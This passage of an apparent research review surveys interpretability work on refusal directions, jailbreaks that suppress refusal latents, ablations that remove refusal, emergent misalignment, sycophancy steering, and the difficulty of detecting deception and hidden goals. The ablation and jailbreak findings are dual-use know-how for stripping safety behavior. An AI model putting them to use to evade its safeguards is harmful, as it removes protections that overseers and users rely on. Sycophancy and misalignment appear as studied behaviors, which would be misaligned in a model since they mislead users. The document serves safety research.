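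Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) drew a similar distinction in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took the ten latents in each layer most similar to the refusal direction, estimated how much each one affected the model's first word, and kept the 20 most influential across all layers. They repeated this for seven categories of harm. They labeled the latents that appeared in every category, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, as refusal latents and the rest as harm latents.

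They then tested whether the harm latents drive the refusal latents by multiplying the harm latents' activations by −3. The refusal latents became 48% less active in Gemma and 51% less active in Llama. As a control, they did the same to random sets containing 100 times as many latents, which reduced the refusal latents' activity by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. The probability that the model would begin with "I", as in "I cannot help", also fell much more than in the control.

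To study jailbreaks, the team compared harmful requests in disguised wording with plain versions of the same requests. When the disguise worked, the refusal latents were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama, compared with 18% and 10% when it failed. Successful disguises also reduced the activity of the harm latents by 49% in Gemma but only 10% in Llama, so the idea that jailbreaks leave a model's recognition of harm intact fits Llama much better than Gemma.

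The two studies may not describe the same representation of harm. Yeo and colleagues considered only latents that resembled the refusal direction, whereas Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction is almost perpendicular to it. Yeo and colleagues also labelled latents by whether the categories shared them, but every category can share a latent that doesn't represent refusal. Still, both groups found that a model can represent a request as harmful and then comply. One remedy is to tie the harmfulness and refusal signals together, which the fine-tuning method in *HARC* (2026) does for both the prompt and the response. The method made models safer without reducing their general capabilities.

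### Refusing for other reasons

Chat models also refuse harmless requests, such as those that leave out a necessary detail, call for an ability the model lacks, or assume that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of prompts covering these cases and several kinds of harmful request. For all but one set, they computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer. The remaining set contained harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake.

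In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between the directions for two kinds of refusal was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for refusing harmful requests were more similar to one another than to the directions for refusals due to missing details or abilities. By this measure, the model represents different kinds of refusal differently.

The team then steered Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B along each direction while the models responded to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They had chosen the prompts so that each unmodified model refused exactly half of each group. The table's "added" columns show the percentage of prompts that each model refused while steered, first for harmful prompts and then for harmless ones. The "removed" columns come from a separate test and show the percentage of previously refused harmful prompts that the model no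 longer refused after ablation.

| Prompts behind the direction | Added, Gemma | Added, Qwen | Removed, Gemma | Removed, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100 / 100 | 94 / 97 | 1.8 | 12.5 |
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| Treating the model as human | 100 / 97 | 96 / 100 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 98 / 97 | 97 / 100 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 50 / 47 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
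| Harmless but often refused | 98 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 4.0 | 73.5 |
| All 11 sets mixed | – | – | 81.1 | 87.1 |

Adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, so no direction made the models better at telling the two apart. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. Steering with the direction for human-like treatment made a model stress that it is not human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

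The direction for incomplete requests was an exception to this uniformity and had almost no effect on how often Qwen refused. Most of the other refusal rates are so close to 100% that the directions had little room to differ. At lower strengths, Joad and colleagues saw the same general trade-off, though refusals rose somewhat more gradually with the directions that did not concern safety.

Removal was much less uniform. Ablating a direction computed from a single set usually left most refusals in place, while ablating one computed from a mixture of all 11 sets stopped 81.1% of them in Gemma, 87.1% in Qwen and 69.5% in Llama. The researchers take this as evidence that the different kinds of refusal share a core. They also report that ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, while models still declined roughly 30–50% of the other requests. That is hard to reconcile with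 the 1.8% for Gemma in the table, so it remains unclear how much one direction controls.

SAE analysis suggested why such different directions have similar effects. A small group of latents was active across all the kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to one topic or style. When the researchers rebuilt each direction from its refusal latents, the result had a cosine similarity of about 0.85 to 0.97 with the original. Steering with the average of only ten latents again raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while random latents had much weaker effects.

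Joad and colleagues subtracted the same benign average to get nearly all their directions. Anything unusual about those benign prompts would therefore show up in every direction and make them look more alike than they are. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem with matched pairs. They studied abstention, which covers any case in which a model withholds an answer, and compared three reasons for it:

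- **Ambiguity:** the release date of the film *Casino Royale*, compared with that of the 2006 film *Casino Royale*
- **Missing knowledge:** the author of an invented novel, compared with the author of *Pride and Prejudice*
- **Harm:** a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door, compared with one on planning a week's meals

They computed a direction for each reason from 64 matched pairs and tested it on 128 others, mainly in Qwen3 4B. Subtracting a direction in the middle layers made the model abstain less, and adding the directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge made it abstain more. Adding the harm direction made the model decline more harmless requests, but it could not increase refusals of harmful requests because the model already declined all of them. Random vectors had no effect. Directions from matched pairs also worked better than directions from unrelated sets of prompts,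 such as the harmful and harmless collections that most refusal research compares.

The three directions had little in common. At the layers where each was most effective, the cosine similarity was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. The cosine similarity between two random directions in this model's 2,560-dimensional activation space would typically differ from 0 by only about 0.02, so the overlap is small but probably real.

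Steering for one reason to abstain also changed abstention for other reasons, but the effects were not always mutual. The harm and missing-knowledge directions each affected all three kinds of abstention, while the ambiguity direction affected abstention for missing knowledge but not for harm. In one example, the model initially responded that it did not recall a character named Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. After the researchers subtracted the harm direction, it invented an actress who had played her. Suppressing refusal to make a model more compliant may therefore also make it more likely to fabricate answers.

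Itai and colleagues conclude that the three directions share a component. The cosines between the directions support this, but the cross-effects are weaker evidence than they seem. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that even perpendicular directions can influence each other through later layers, so two separate mechanisms could produce the same cross-effects.

A model may also refuse because someone tells it to. Wang and colleagues instructed models to refuse every request, even a question about nuclear fission and fusion. They then computed directions from pairs of refusing and compliant answers to the same harmless questions. Using five directions together still did not reliably control this kind of refusal. In Qwen, ablating three or more also made the text less coherent, which accounts for some of the failures. The result may help explain why Llama 2 kept refusing under its default system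 prompt after Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction. But that prompt mainly concerned harm, and in the newer models one direction was still enough to suppress refusal when the models were told to refuse only harmful requests.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and what they write can change whether they refuse. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, examined prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its reasoning. Given the same finished chain of thought, the model's final answer hardly varied. To find where in the chain the outcome was determined, they cut each chain off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. They had the model continue from each cut ten times and scored how harmful the responses were.

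For these prompts, the model sometimes refused a request and sometimes did not refuse the same request, so no measurement at the end of the request could fully predict the outcome. Researchers who study refusal only at that point, as Arditi and colleagues did in 2024, would miss part of the process.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tracked refusal through the whole chain of thought. They trained a probe on 256 examples to predict from an activation whether a model would refuse, and it was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it at every token as reasoning models responded to harmful requests. The models included QwQ, Phi-4-Reasoning and several smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

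In models with weak safety training, the refusal score rose during the reasoning and leveled off at about the same height as in safer models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning, and the model complied. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often.

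To find the cause, they applied the probe to each attention head's output separately. A few heads strongly lowered the refusal score, and ablating about 3% of heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. The team also used the cliff to choose training data. Fine-tuning on only the examples with the largest drops, less than 2% of the safety data, improved safety about as much as fine-tuning on all of it.

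The probe may have learned to detect harm as well as refusal, because its training examples of refusals came from a collection of harmful requests, while its ordinary answers came from a general chat dataset. The high score during the reasoning might therefore show only that the model recognizes harm, not that it is about to refuse. Even so, the ablation results show that the heads affect refusal.

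Steering seems to depend little on whether a model reasons first. Itai and colleagues ran Qwen3 4B with reasoning switched on and off, and their interventions had nearly the same pattern of effects in both settings. The average correlations between the two were 0.94 for abstention on queries that called for it and 0.93 on queries the model should have answered.

### Agents

An agent acts through tools such as a browser or an email account, so it can do harm even when its reply to the user contains nothing harmful. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares how five models respond to harmful requests with and without tools. In Qwen, Mistral, Command-R and Gemma, activation along the refusal direction was significantly lower when tools were available. Llama showed no clear change.

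When the researchers restored the weaker signal, agents still failed to refuse in some cases, which suggests that the weaker signal was not the only reason they complied. Adding the direction had been enough to cause refusal in ordinary chat, but it was not enough when the prompts offered tools. The experiment can't establish that the tools caused this difference, because the prompts that offered them were also worded differently.

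Ablating the direction had an equally unclear effect on what the agents did. The share of prompts on which the agent called a tool rose for some models and fell for others, by roughly 5 to 22 percentage points. Of the calls the ablated models made, 64–78% were unsafe, compared with 61–89% before ablation. A direction that researchers found by studying written refusals therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether an agent will take a harmful action.

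### Control without explanation

Joad and colleagues found that steering a model by adding different refusal directions had similar effects, but removing those directions had uneven effects. This could happen if the model declines harmful requests and incomplete requests through two separate processes that feed into the same later component, which produces the refusal. Adding a vector that activates this component would cause refusals whichever process the vector came from, while removing a direction that belongs to only one process would leave the other intact. A researcher who had only added directions might have concluded that refusal has a single mechanism.

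Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced what happens inside a model after someone adds a refusal vector. They produced three vectors for the same layer, one by difference in means and two by training. The vectors were not very similar, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42. For each vector, the team estimated how much every connection between the model's components contributed to the change in its output, and assembled the most important connections into a circuit. They then tested each circuit by letting the added vector affect only the connections inside it:

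faithfulness = (effect with the circuit alone) / (effect with the whole model)

With the difference-in-means vector, about 10% of the connections in Gemma 2 2B, 11% in Llama 3.2 3B and 8% in Qwen3 8B were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. The researchers compared the circuits for all three vectors in Gemma and Llama. In each pair, about 90% or more of the smaller circuit's connections were also in the larger one. A circuit found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of another. Random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10%.

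An attention head first determines which tokens to read from and then passes on information from them. When the researchers froze the first step at its unsteered values, steering became only 8.83% less effective on average, so the steering vectors mainly change what the heads pass on. The researchers could also set 85–96% of each vector's numbers to zero and keep most of its effect.

These results help explain why quite different vectors can all make a model refuse. The vectors act through largely the same later connections. But Cheng and colleagues built their circuits from the difference between a steered model and an unsteered one, so the circuits show how an added vector produces a refusal. A model that refuses a harmful request without steering may also rely on connections that the vector never affects.

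## Experiments that apply the same methods to other behaviors

Emergent misalignment and sycophancy take more work to label than refusal, because someone has to read the whole answer, but a second language model can do most of the reading. This makes them a reasonable first test of whether the methods from refusal research work on other behaviors. Researchers have found directions for both and used them to make models misbehave more. They have had less success removing either behavior, and some of the directions affect much more than the behavior they are named for.

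### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. When the team presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, most of the broader harm disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions the team had selected and 6% on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance.

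Researchers can look for a misalignment direction in much the same way as a refusal direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses 50 pairs of answers to the same prompts, one aligned and one misaligned, averages the activations over each answer, and takes the mean difference. The two answers in a pair contain different words, whereas Arditi and colleagues measured activations at chat-format tokens that are the same in every prompt. The researchers warn that their direction may therefore reflect the content or style of the answers, and they don't treat it as a direct measure of misalignment.

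Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided this problem by keeping the words the same. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5 14B write an answer, then ran that same answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations should then reflect how the prompt described the speaker.

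Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and reduced the differences in each domain to four main directions. These directions span a subspace, which contains every weighted sum of them. On an overlap scale where identical subspaces score 1, subspaces from different domains scored 0.513 on average, while two random ones would score about 0.0008. The part the domains shared had an overlap of 0.182 with a similar subspace for writing style, so style accounts for some of the shared part but not most of it.

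Nadaf then added and removed this shared subspace, as Arditi and colleagues had done with the refusal direction. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Nadaf counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Adding the subspace to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4% as the strength increased, while a random vector of the same size had no effect.

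The effect of removing the persona subspace depended on whether Nadaf removed it from the activations or the training gradients. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left them at 27.5%. But removing the persona subspace from the gradients, which determine how the weights change at each step, left the rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention.

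The gradient intervention prevents certain weights from changing along the subspace but doesn't stop the model's activations from moving along it. Nadaf suggests that the weight changes responsible for misalignment lie mostly in other directions and still increase activity in the subspace when the model runs. The two experiments also trained different sets of weights, so they aren't exactly comparable. Even so, a direction that controls a behavior through activations may be a poor guide to which weights to change. Editing the weights after training also failed. After one such edit, steering at the same strength as before still brought the misalignment back, and when Nadaf extracted the subspace again, about 97% of it lay inside the original subspace, which the edit should have cleared.

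Removing the persona subspace from activations after fine-tuning is the closest comparison to the experiment by Arditi and colleagues, who ablated the refusal direction in finished models. Removing the subspace reduced misaligned answers by 36% in relative terms (95% confidence interval, 17% to 52%), whereas ablating the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B reduced the refusal score by about 99%. The persona subspace was therefore sufficient to cause misalignment, but only partly necessary for it after the harmful training.

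Nadaf extracted the subspace before fine-tuning, so a direction taken from the misaligned model might remove more. Nadaf cites earlier studies in which single persona-like features could increase or decrease misalignment. Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction. Nadaf similarly found that the changes in three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes.

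Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, and its score for that behavior fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf could not tell whether the intervention had removed misalignment or the model's ability to play any bad character. General capability tests might have helped, as they did for the refusal direction, but Nadaf did not run them on this model.

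The labels were also less dependable than those for refusal. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. This is the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found. The judge model used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so a small change in its habits could move many answers across the threshold. Nadaf therefore relied mainly on a second measure, which compares how likely the model is to produce fixed misaligned and aligned answers:

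margin = mean log *p*(misaligned answer) − mean log *p*(aligned answer)

In 69% of the 75 groups of prompts, the first training step on insecure code pushed the model further toward misalignment, by this measure, than the first step on the educational version did. The measure can detect changes too small to appear in the model's own answers, but for the same reason it is less useful for predicting how the model will behave.

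Steering alone can also produce emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a moderate steering strength caused the most misalignment in Qwen3.5 27B. At higher strengths the text stopped making sense, which lowered the misalignment score without making the model safe. Steering at layers 24 and 25 caused almost no misalignment, so the choice of layer matters, as it does for refusal.

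All of Nadaf's results come from one model, and Nadaf notes that Schreiber and Goldstein had trouble reproducing emergent misalignment in many open models.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied similar methods to character traits in 2025 and called the resulting directions persona vectors. One trait was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) describes Chen and colleagues' work as automating difference in means to monitor and change sycophancy at scale.

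The researchers also used the vectors during training, in a method called preventative steering. They added the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trained on examples that display it, then stopped once training ended. The model ended up with less of the trait than it would have had without the steering, even though adding the same vector to a finished model increases the trait.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, give a simplified explanation. Suppose the training examples call for a certain amount of a trait, *a*†, and the researchers supply an amount *β* from outside. Training then settles on the amount *a* that the model itself supplies by minimizing

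*J*(*a*) = (*w*/2)(*a* + *β* − *a*†)² + (*ρ*/2)(*a* − *a*₀)²

Here *a*₀ is the amount the model started with, *w* is how strongly training pulls it toward the examples, and *ρ* is how strongly it resists change. The solution is

*a* = [*w*(*a*† − *β*) + *ρa*₀] / (*w* + *ρ*)

For example, let *a*₀ = 0, *a*† = 4, *w* = 3 and *ρ* = 1. Without steering, the model learns to supply 3 units of the trait. If the researchers add 2 units during training, it learns to supply only 1.5. If they subtract 2 units, it learns to supply 4.5 to make up for the loss. When the steering is removed after training, the model keeps what it learned.

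Wang, Zou and Wu tested this prediction on Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones, and steered during training with the SAE latent that best distinguished sycophantic answers from independent ones. Adding the latent's direction reduced the 35B model's rate of sycophantic answers on 400 test prompts from about 86% without steering to about 33%. Subtracting a modest amount of it made all three models more sycophantic.

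The same reasoning may explain a result that Nadaf cites from Drake and Eberstadt. They steered a 7B model away from a misaligned persona while fine-tuning it, and the share of misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%. Training can compensate for a subtracted vector, but not for ablation, which sets the component to zero however the weights change.

Penalizing activity along a trait's direction during training is less reliable. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the model came to represent the trait along other directions. Coalson and Hong used a similar effect when they ablated refusal directions during training so that models would develop new ways to refuse. Nadaf's model, by contrast, did not become misaligned by another route, even after a second pass through the training data.

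### Separating kinds of sycophancy

Vennemeyer and colleagues asked whether sycophancy is one behavior or several. They used arithmetic and simple facts, which made the labels exact. Agreeing with a user who claims that 18 − 12 = 5 counts as sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with a user who says 6 counts as genuine agreement. An answer that begins "You are brilliant" contains sycophantic praise, whether or not the arithmetic is right. The team kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that ignorance could not explain its agreement with a wrong claim.

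They computed a difference-in-means direction for each of the three behaviors in Qwen3 30B. In layers 2 to 10, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. So the model distinguishes sycophantic from genuine agreement internally, even though the two can look identical in its output.

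Steering along each direction strongly changed the corresponding behavior and had little effect on the other two. The team saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. The methods clearly transferred to these behaviors, and the effects were more selective than in much of the work on refusal, where steering along different directions often had nearly the same effect on how much a model refused.

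The method can also give a direction for the wrong behavior. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested Llama 3 8B on 25 topics, each with two opposing statements. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is probably deferring to the user. Other topics had a correct side, such as whether the Earth is flat or round. Buchan took the average activation before answers that disagreed with the user, subtracted the average activation before answers that agreed, and added the difference to the model's activations at layer 8.

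On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, steering reduced its agreement by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. But steering also reduced its agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% from a starting rate of 96%. Testing only false statements and opinions would have missed this side effect, because the model rarely agreed with the false statements even before steering.

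The vector therefore captured agreement in general more than sycophancy. However, steering had a much larger effect on sycophantic agreement, and Buchan could predict the size of the effect from how readily the model agreed with both sides of a topic. The correlation was 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Perhaps the model's agreement on matters of taste is simply weaker and easier to reverse.

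Buchan found that the two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces in Llama too, but the steering vector projected equally onto both. This is compatible with Vennemeyer and colleagues' results because they compared sycophantic agreement with its absence, while Buchan compared all agreement with all disagreement. The layer may also matter, since Buchan steered at layer 8, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two directions separate only after the early layers. But Buchan's vector was also unselective at layer 16 and had almost no effect at layer 24.

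Buchan contrasts sycophancy with refusal and considers the refusal direction specific to refusal. This overstates how specific that direction is, because Arditi and colleagues had also used a broad contrast, and subtracting Itai and colleagues' harm direction could make a model invent facts.

### Sycophancy and useful updating

A model should change its answer when it receives good evidence, so removing every tendency to defer would also be harmful. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how models respond to claims from users and from apparently reliable sources, such as an expert or a textbook. Half the claims were wrong, and the other half corrected a mistake the model had made.

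Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus also accepted answers from reliable sources less often (27%, compared with 98% for Sonnet), so its lower rate with users doesn't by itself show that it is less sycophantic. Prompts that discouraged sycophancy reduced acceptance of answers from both users and reliable sources, as did activation steering in open models.

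To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues removed individual weights instead of a direction. Setting a weight *w* to zero changes the loss ℓ, which measures how unlikely a given answer is, by approximately

change in loss = −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

One team looked for weights whose removal would make sycophantic answers less likely, and excluded those that mattered most for ordinary answers. Setting 1,000 of their billions of weights to zero made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B less sycophantic on new questions and new wordings, and left performance on unrelated tasks close to normal. The models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, although the team had not used any such corrections to choose the weights.

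When they repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with different random samples. The two behaviors therefore share only part of their mechanism. The team found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with too much praise for a user's work or too much support for their moral views. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' view that the word "sycophancy" covers several behaviors.

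Shapira and colleagues also tried probes and steering vectors, but these generalized less reliably to new questions and wordings than removing weights did. Nadaf found the opposite for misalignment, where interventions on activations worked better than edits to the weights. The difference may come from how they chose which weights to change. Shapira and colleagues estimated each weight's effect on the behavior, while Nadaf started from a subspace of activations and tried to remove it from the weights.

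### Whether less sycophancy means more refusal

A model that is too eager to please might also be too willing to help with harmful requests. If so, reducing sycophancy should increase refusal. Wang, Zou and Wu tested this by giving 296 clearly harmful requests to the models they had steered during training. They had used harmful requests as one of the seven kinds of prompt for finding the sycophancy latent, which made the effect more likely to extend to refusal.

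In the 35B model, steering during training reduced sycophancy by 62.0% in relative terms but increased refusal by only 2.1%, or about five more refusals across the 296 requests. In the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 percentage points and refusal also fell, by 7.1 points. In the 9B model, refusal fell slightly. Steering in the other direction made all three models more sycophantic without consistently reducing refusal. Steering with directions from randomly chosen SAE latents could increase refusal by as much or more, so the small increase in the 35B model may have had little to do with sycophancy.

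The results were different when the user put pressure on the models. The researchers added a short message to each harmful request. These messages appealed to praise, trust, dependence or fear of disappointment, and in one the user said that refusing would "feel like a betrayal". Ordinary training on sycophantic answers made the models much less likely to refuse under this pressure, and steering during that training prevented much of the drop in refusals. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

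| Model | Refusal under pressure: change from ordinary sycophancy training | Gain over ordinary training from adding steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | −7.8 | +17.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | −25.3 | +14.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −27.7 | +26.4 |

The 35B model in this table was steered more strongly than the version whose direct refusal rose by 2.1%. It also refused more without pressure, but its refusal under pressure rose 4.9 times as much. In the 2B model, refusal under pressure rose above its level before any sycophancy training.

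Sycophancy and refusal may therefore be connected mainly when pleasing the user is part of the request. But the added messages also told the model to answer directly, and two of them explicitly told it not to refuse, so a model might resist them either because it is less eager to please or because it has become less obedient to instructions in general.

Steering for other behaviors can unintentionally affect refusal. Buchan cites a study by Li and colleagues in which vectors for behaviors that seemed unrelated to safety changed how often jailbreaks succeeded. The effect depended on the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. Refusal is therefore worth measuring whenever someone steers a chat model.

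### Comparing the methods

Vennemeyer and colleagues chose difference in means partly because of its results on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues. It steered models better than SAEs did and about as well as supervised probes. Subtracting averages was therefore more useful than training a second network, at least when researchers had labeled examples of the concept they wanted to control.

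Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had also published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks, has changed its strategy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures whether its methods help solve them. By that standard, a more detailed description of a model is an advantage only if it leads to better detection or control.

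*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) describes a method that finds groups of neurons that activate together in the feed-forward layers and records which inputs activate each group. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, the resulting features steered better than both SAE latents and difference in means. So the poor results for SAEs don't show that every method for finding features without labels is worse than one that contrasts labeled examples.

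Individual neurons can also be useful for interpretability. Researchers had largely abandoned them because many neurons respond to several unrelated inputs, concepts seem to change form between layers, and a fact may be spread over many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They found that a neuron can make the same contribution for unrelated inputs. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name John for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

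A neuron adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream each time, so researchers can steer a model with that vector without any training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

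The availability of labeled examples explains much of this pattern. If researchers can collect good examples of a behavior, difference in means and probes take little compute and are hard to beat. SAEs have the advantage when no one knows which behavior to look for. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), OpenAI researchers compared a model before and after fine-tuning that had made it misaligned. They first selected the latents whose activity had changed most, which gave them a short list of possible causes to test.

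Successful steering also does not establish that a direction represents a single concept, whichever method produced it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each worked for their own task, but whose sum steered the model toward an unrelated third. If each direction represented one concept, a stronger vector should produce more of that concept, and adding two vectors should combine their concepts.

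These vectors show that a network can respond to a vector in ways its effects at one strength would not predict. Hewitt trained them to have unusual effects, though, so they don't show that refusal or sycophancy directions behave this way. Wang, Zou and Wu saw a related problem when they steered during training. At low strengths, the sycophancy latent had clearer effects than the random ones, but at higher strengths some random latents reduced sycophancy in the 35B model as much as the sycophancy latent did.

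### Whether refusal is unusually steerable

Researchers have increased each of these behaviors by adding a vector. The results for removal are more varied, as the table shows.

| Behavior and model | Source | Effect of adding | Effect of removing or subtracting | Known side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama 3 8B | Arditi and colleagues | Model refuses harmless requests | Refusal score falls by 99% | Slightly worse prediction of ordinary text |
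| Emergent misalignment, Qwen2.5 14B | Nadaf | Misaligned answers rise from 0% to 45.4% | Misaligned answers fall by 36% after training | Incoherent text at high strength |
| Sycophancy, Qwen3.5 2B | Wang, Zou and Wu | 87.7% of independent answers become sycophantic | 57.4% of sycophantic answers become objective | Some repetitive or unclear answers |
| Agreement on matters of taste and similar topics, Llama 3 8B | Buchan | Not tested | Agreement falls by 89% | Agreement with true statements falls by 14% |

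By this comparison, refusal is unusually easy to remove, but not unusually easy to cause. It may be easier to remove partly because a model often commits to a refusal in its first few words, and if it doesn't produce them, it has usually begun to comply. A misaligned answer can develop over several sentences and take many forms, so other parts of the network may be able to contribute to it at more points.

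The measurements may exaggerate the difference. The refusal score checks only for stock phrases, while judges of misalignment and sycophancy consider the whole answer. The interventions also differed. Arditi and colleagues removed a direction at every layer, Nadaf removed a subspace at three layers, and the sycophancy researchers subtracted a vector at one layer.

In Panickssery and colleagues' 2023 experiments, steering changed corrigibility in free text but hardly affected refusal. Refusal became much easier to control once researchers measured activations at the end of the prompt and ablated the refusal direction throughout the network. Refusal may therefore seem easier to steer than other behaviors partly because researchers have put so much work into finding the right intervention.

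Results also vary within a single behavior. Buchan cites work by Tan and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the effect of steering differed greatly from one input to another and often weakened on unfamiliar kinds of input. An average can hide this variation, because a vector that changes half of all answers completely may have the same average effect as one that changes every answer a little, though only the second would be dependable on any particular prompt.

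## Conceptual arguments about deception and goals

The refusal experiments were possible because researchers could tell which responses were refusals, and because the models had an internal variable, the refusal direction, that largely determined whether they refused. Researchers may not be able to tell which responses are deceptive or serve a hidden goal, and models may not have a comparable variable for either.

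### From mental states to internal variables

In 2025, Angelou and Smith examined the need for an internal variable. People often describe a chat model in mental terms, such as beliefs and wants, while interpretability researchers describe it in terms of activations and the operations that change them. A deception detector has to connect the two descriptions. In the easiest case, which Angelou and Smith call a simple correspondence, one internal variable matches one mental state. Their example is the refusal direction. Instead of saying that the model has decided to refuse, a researcher can measure how far its activations extend along that direction.

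In a 2024 essay, *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith pointed out that a variable like the refusal direction represents a decision but not the reasons for it. This matters little for refusal, because a response counts as a refusal whatever the reason for it, but strategic deception is defined partly by its purpose.

Angelou and Smith describe three other ways a mental state could relate to a model's internals. In one, the state is a composite of simpler states. To deceive strategically, a model probably needs to represent the world, itself and what the user believes, to pursue a goal over time, and perhaps to hide its reasoning. Each of these might have its own variable even if deception does not. But honest behavior uses most of them too. A good teacher, for example, also has to represent what a student believes. A detector would therefore have to recognize the combination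 that makes an act deceptive.

A model could also have redundant representations, such as several versions of the same fact that it uses for differently worded questions. Wollschläger and colleagues' cones of refusal directions are another example, but this redundancy rarely mattered because ablating one direction was usually enough to suppress refusal. A lie detector that reads only one of several representations could miss every lie that depends on another.

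The hardest possibility is a tacit state, which shows up in a system's behavior but matches no particular variable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who developed the idea, recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description predicted the program's play well, although nothing in the code stated that rule.

Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches possible continuations before it moves. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep gave A the higher expected value. Some variable must record the choice, and part of the program estimates how good each position is, but the reason for the choice may exist only in the search as a whole.

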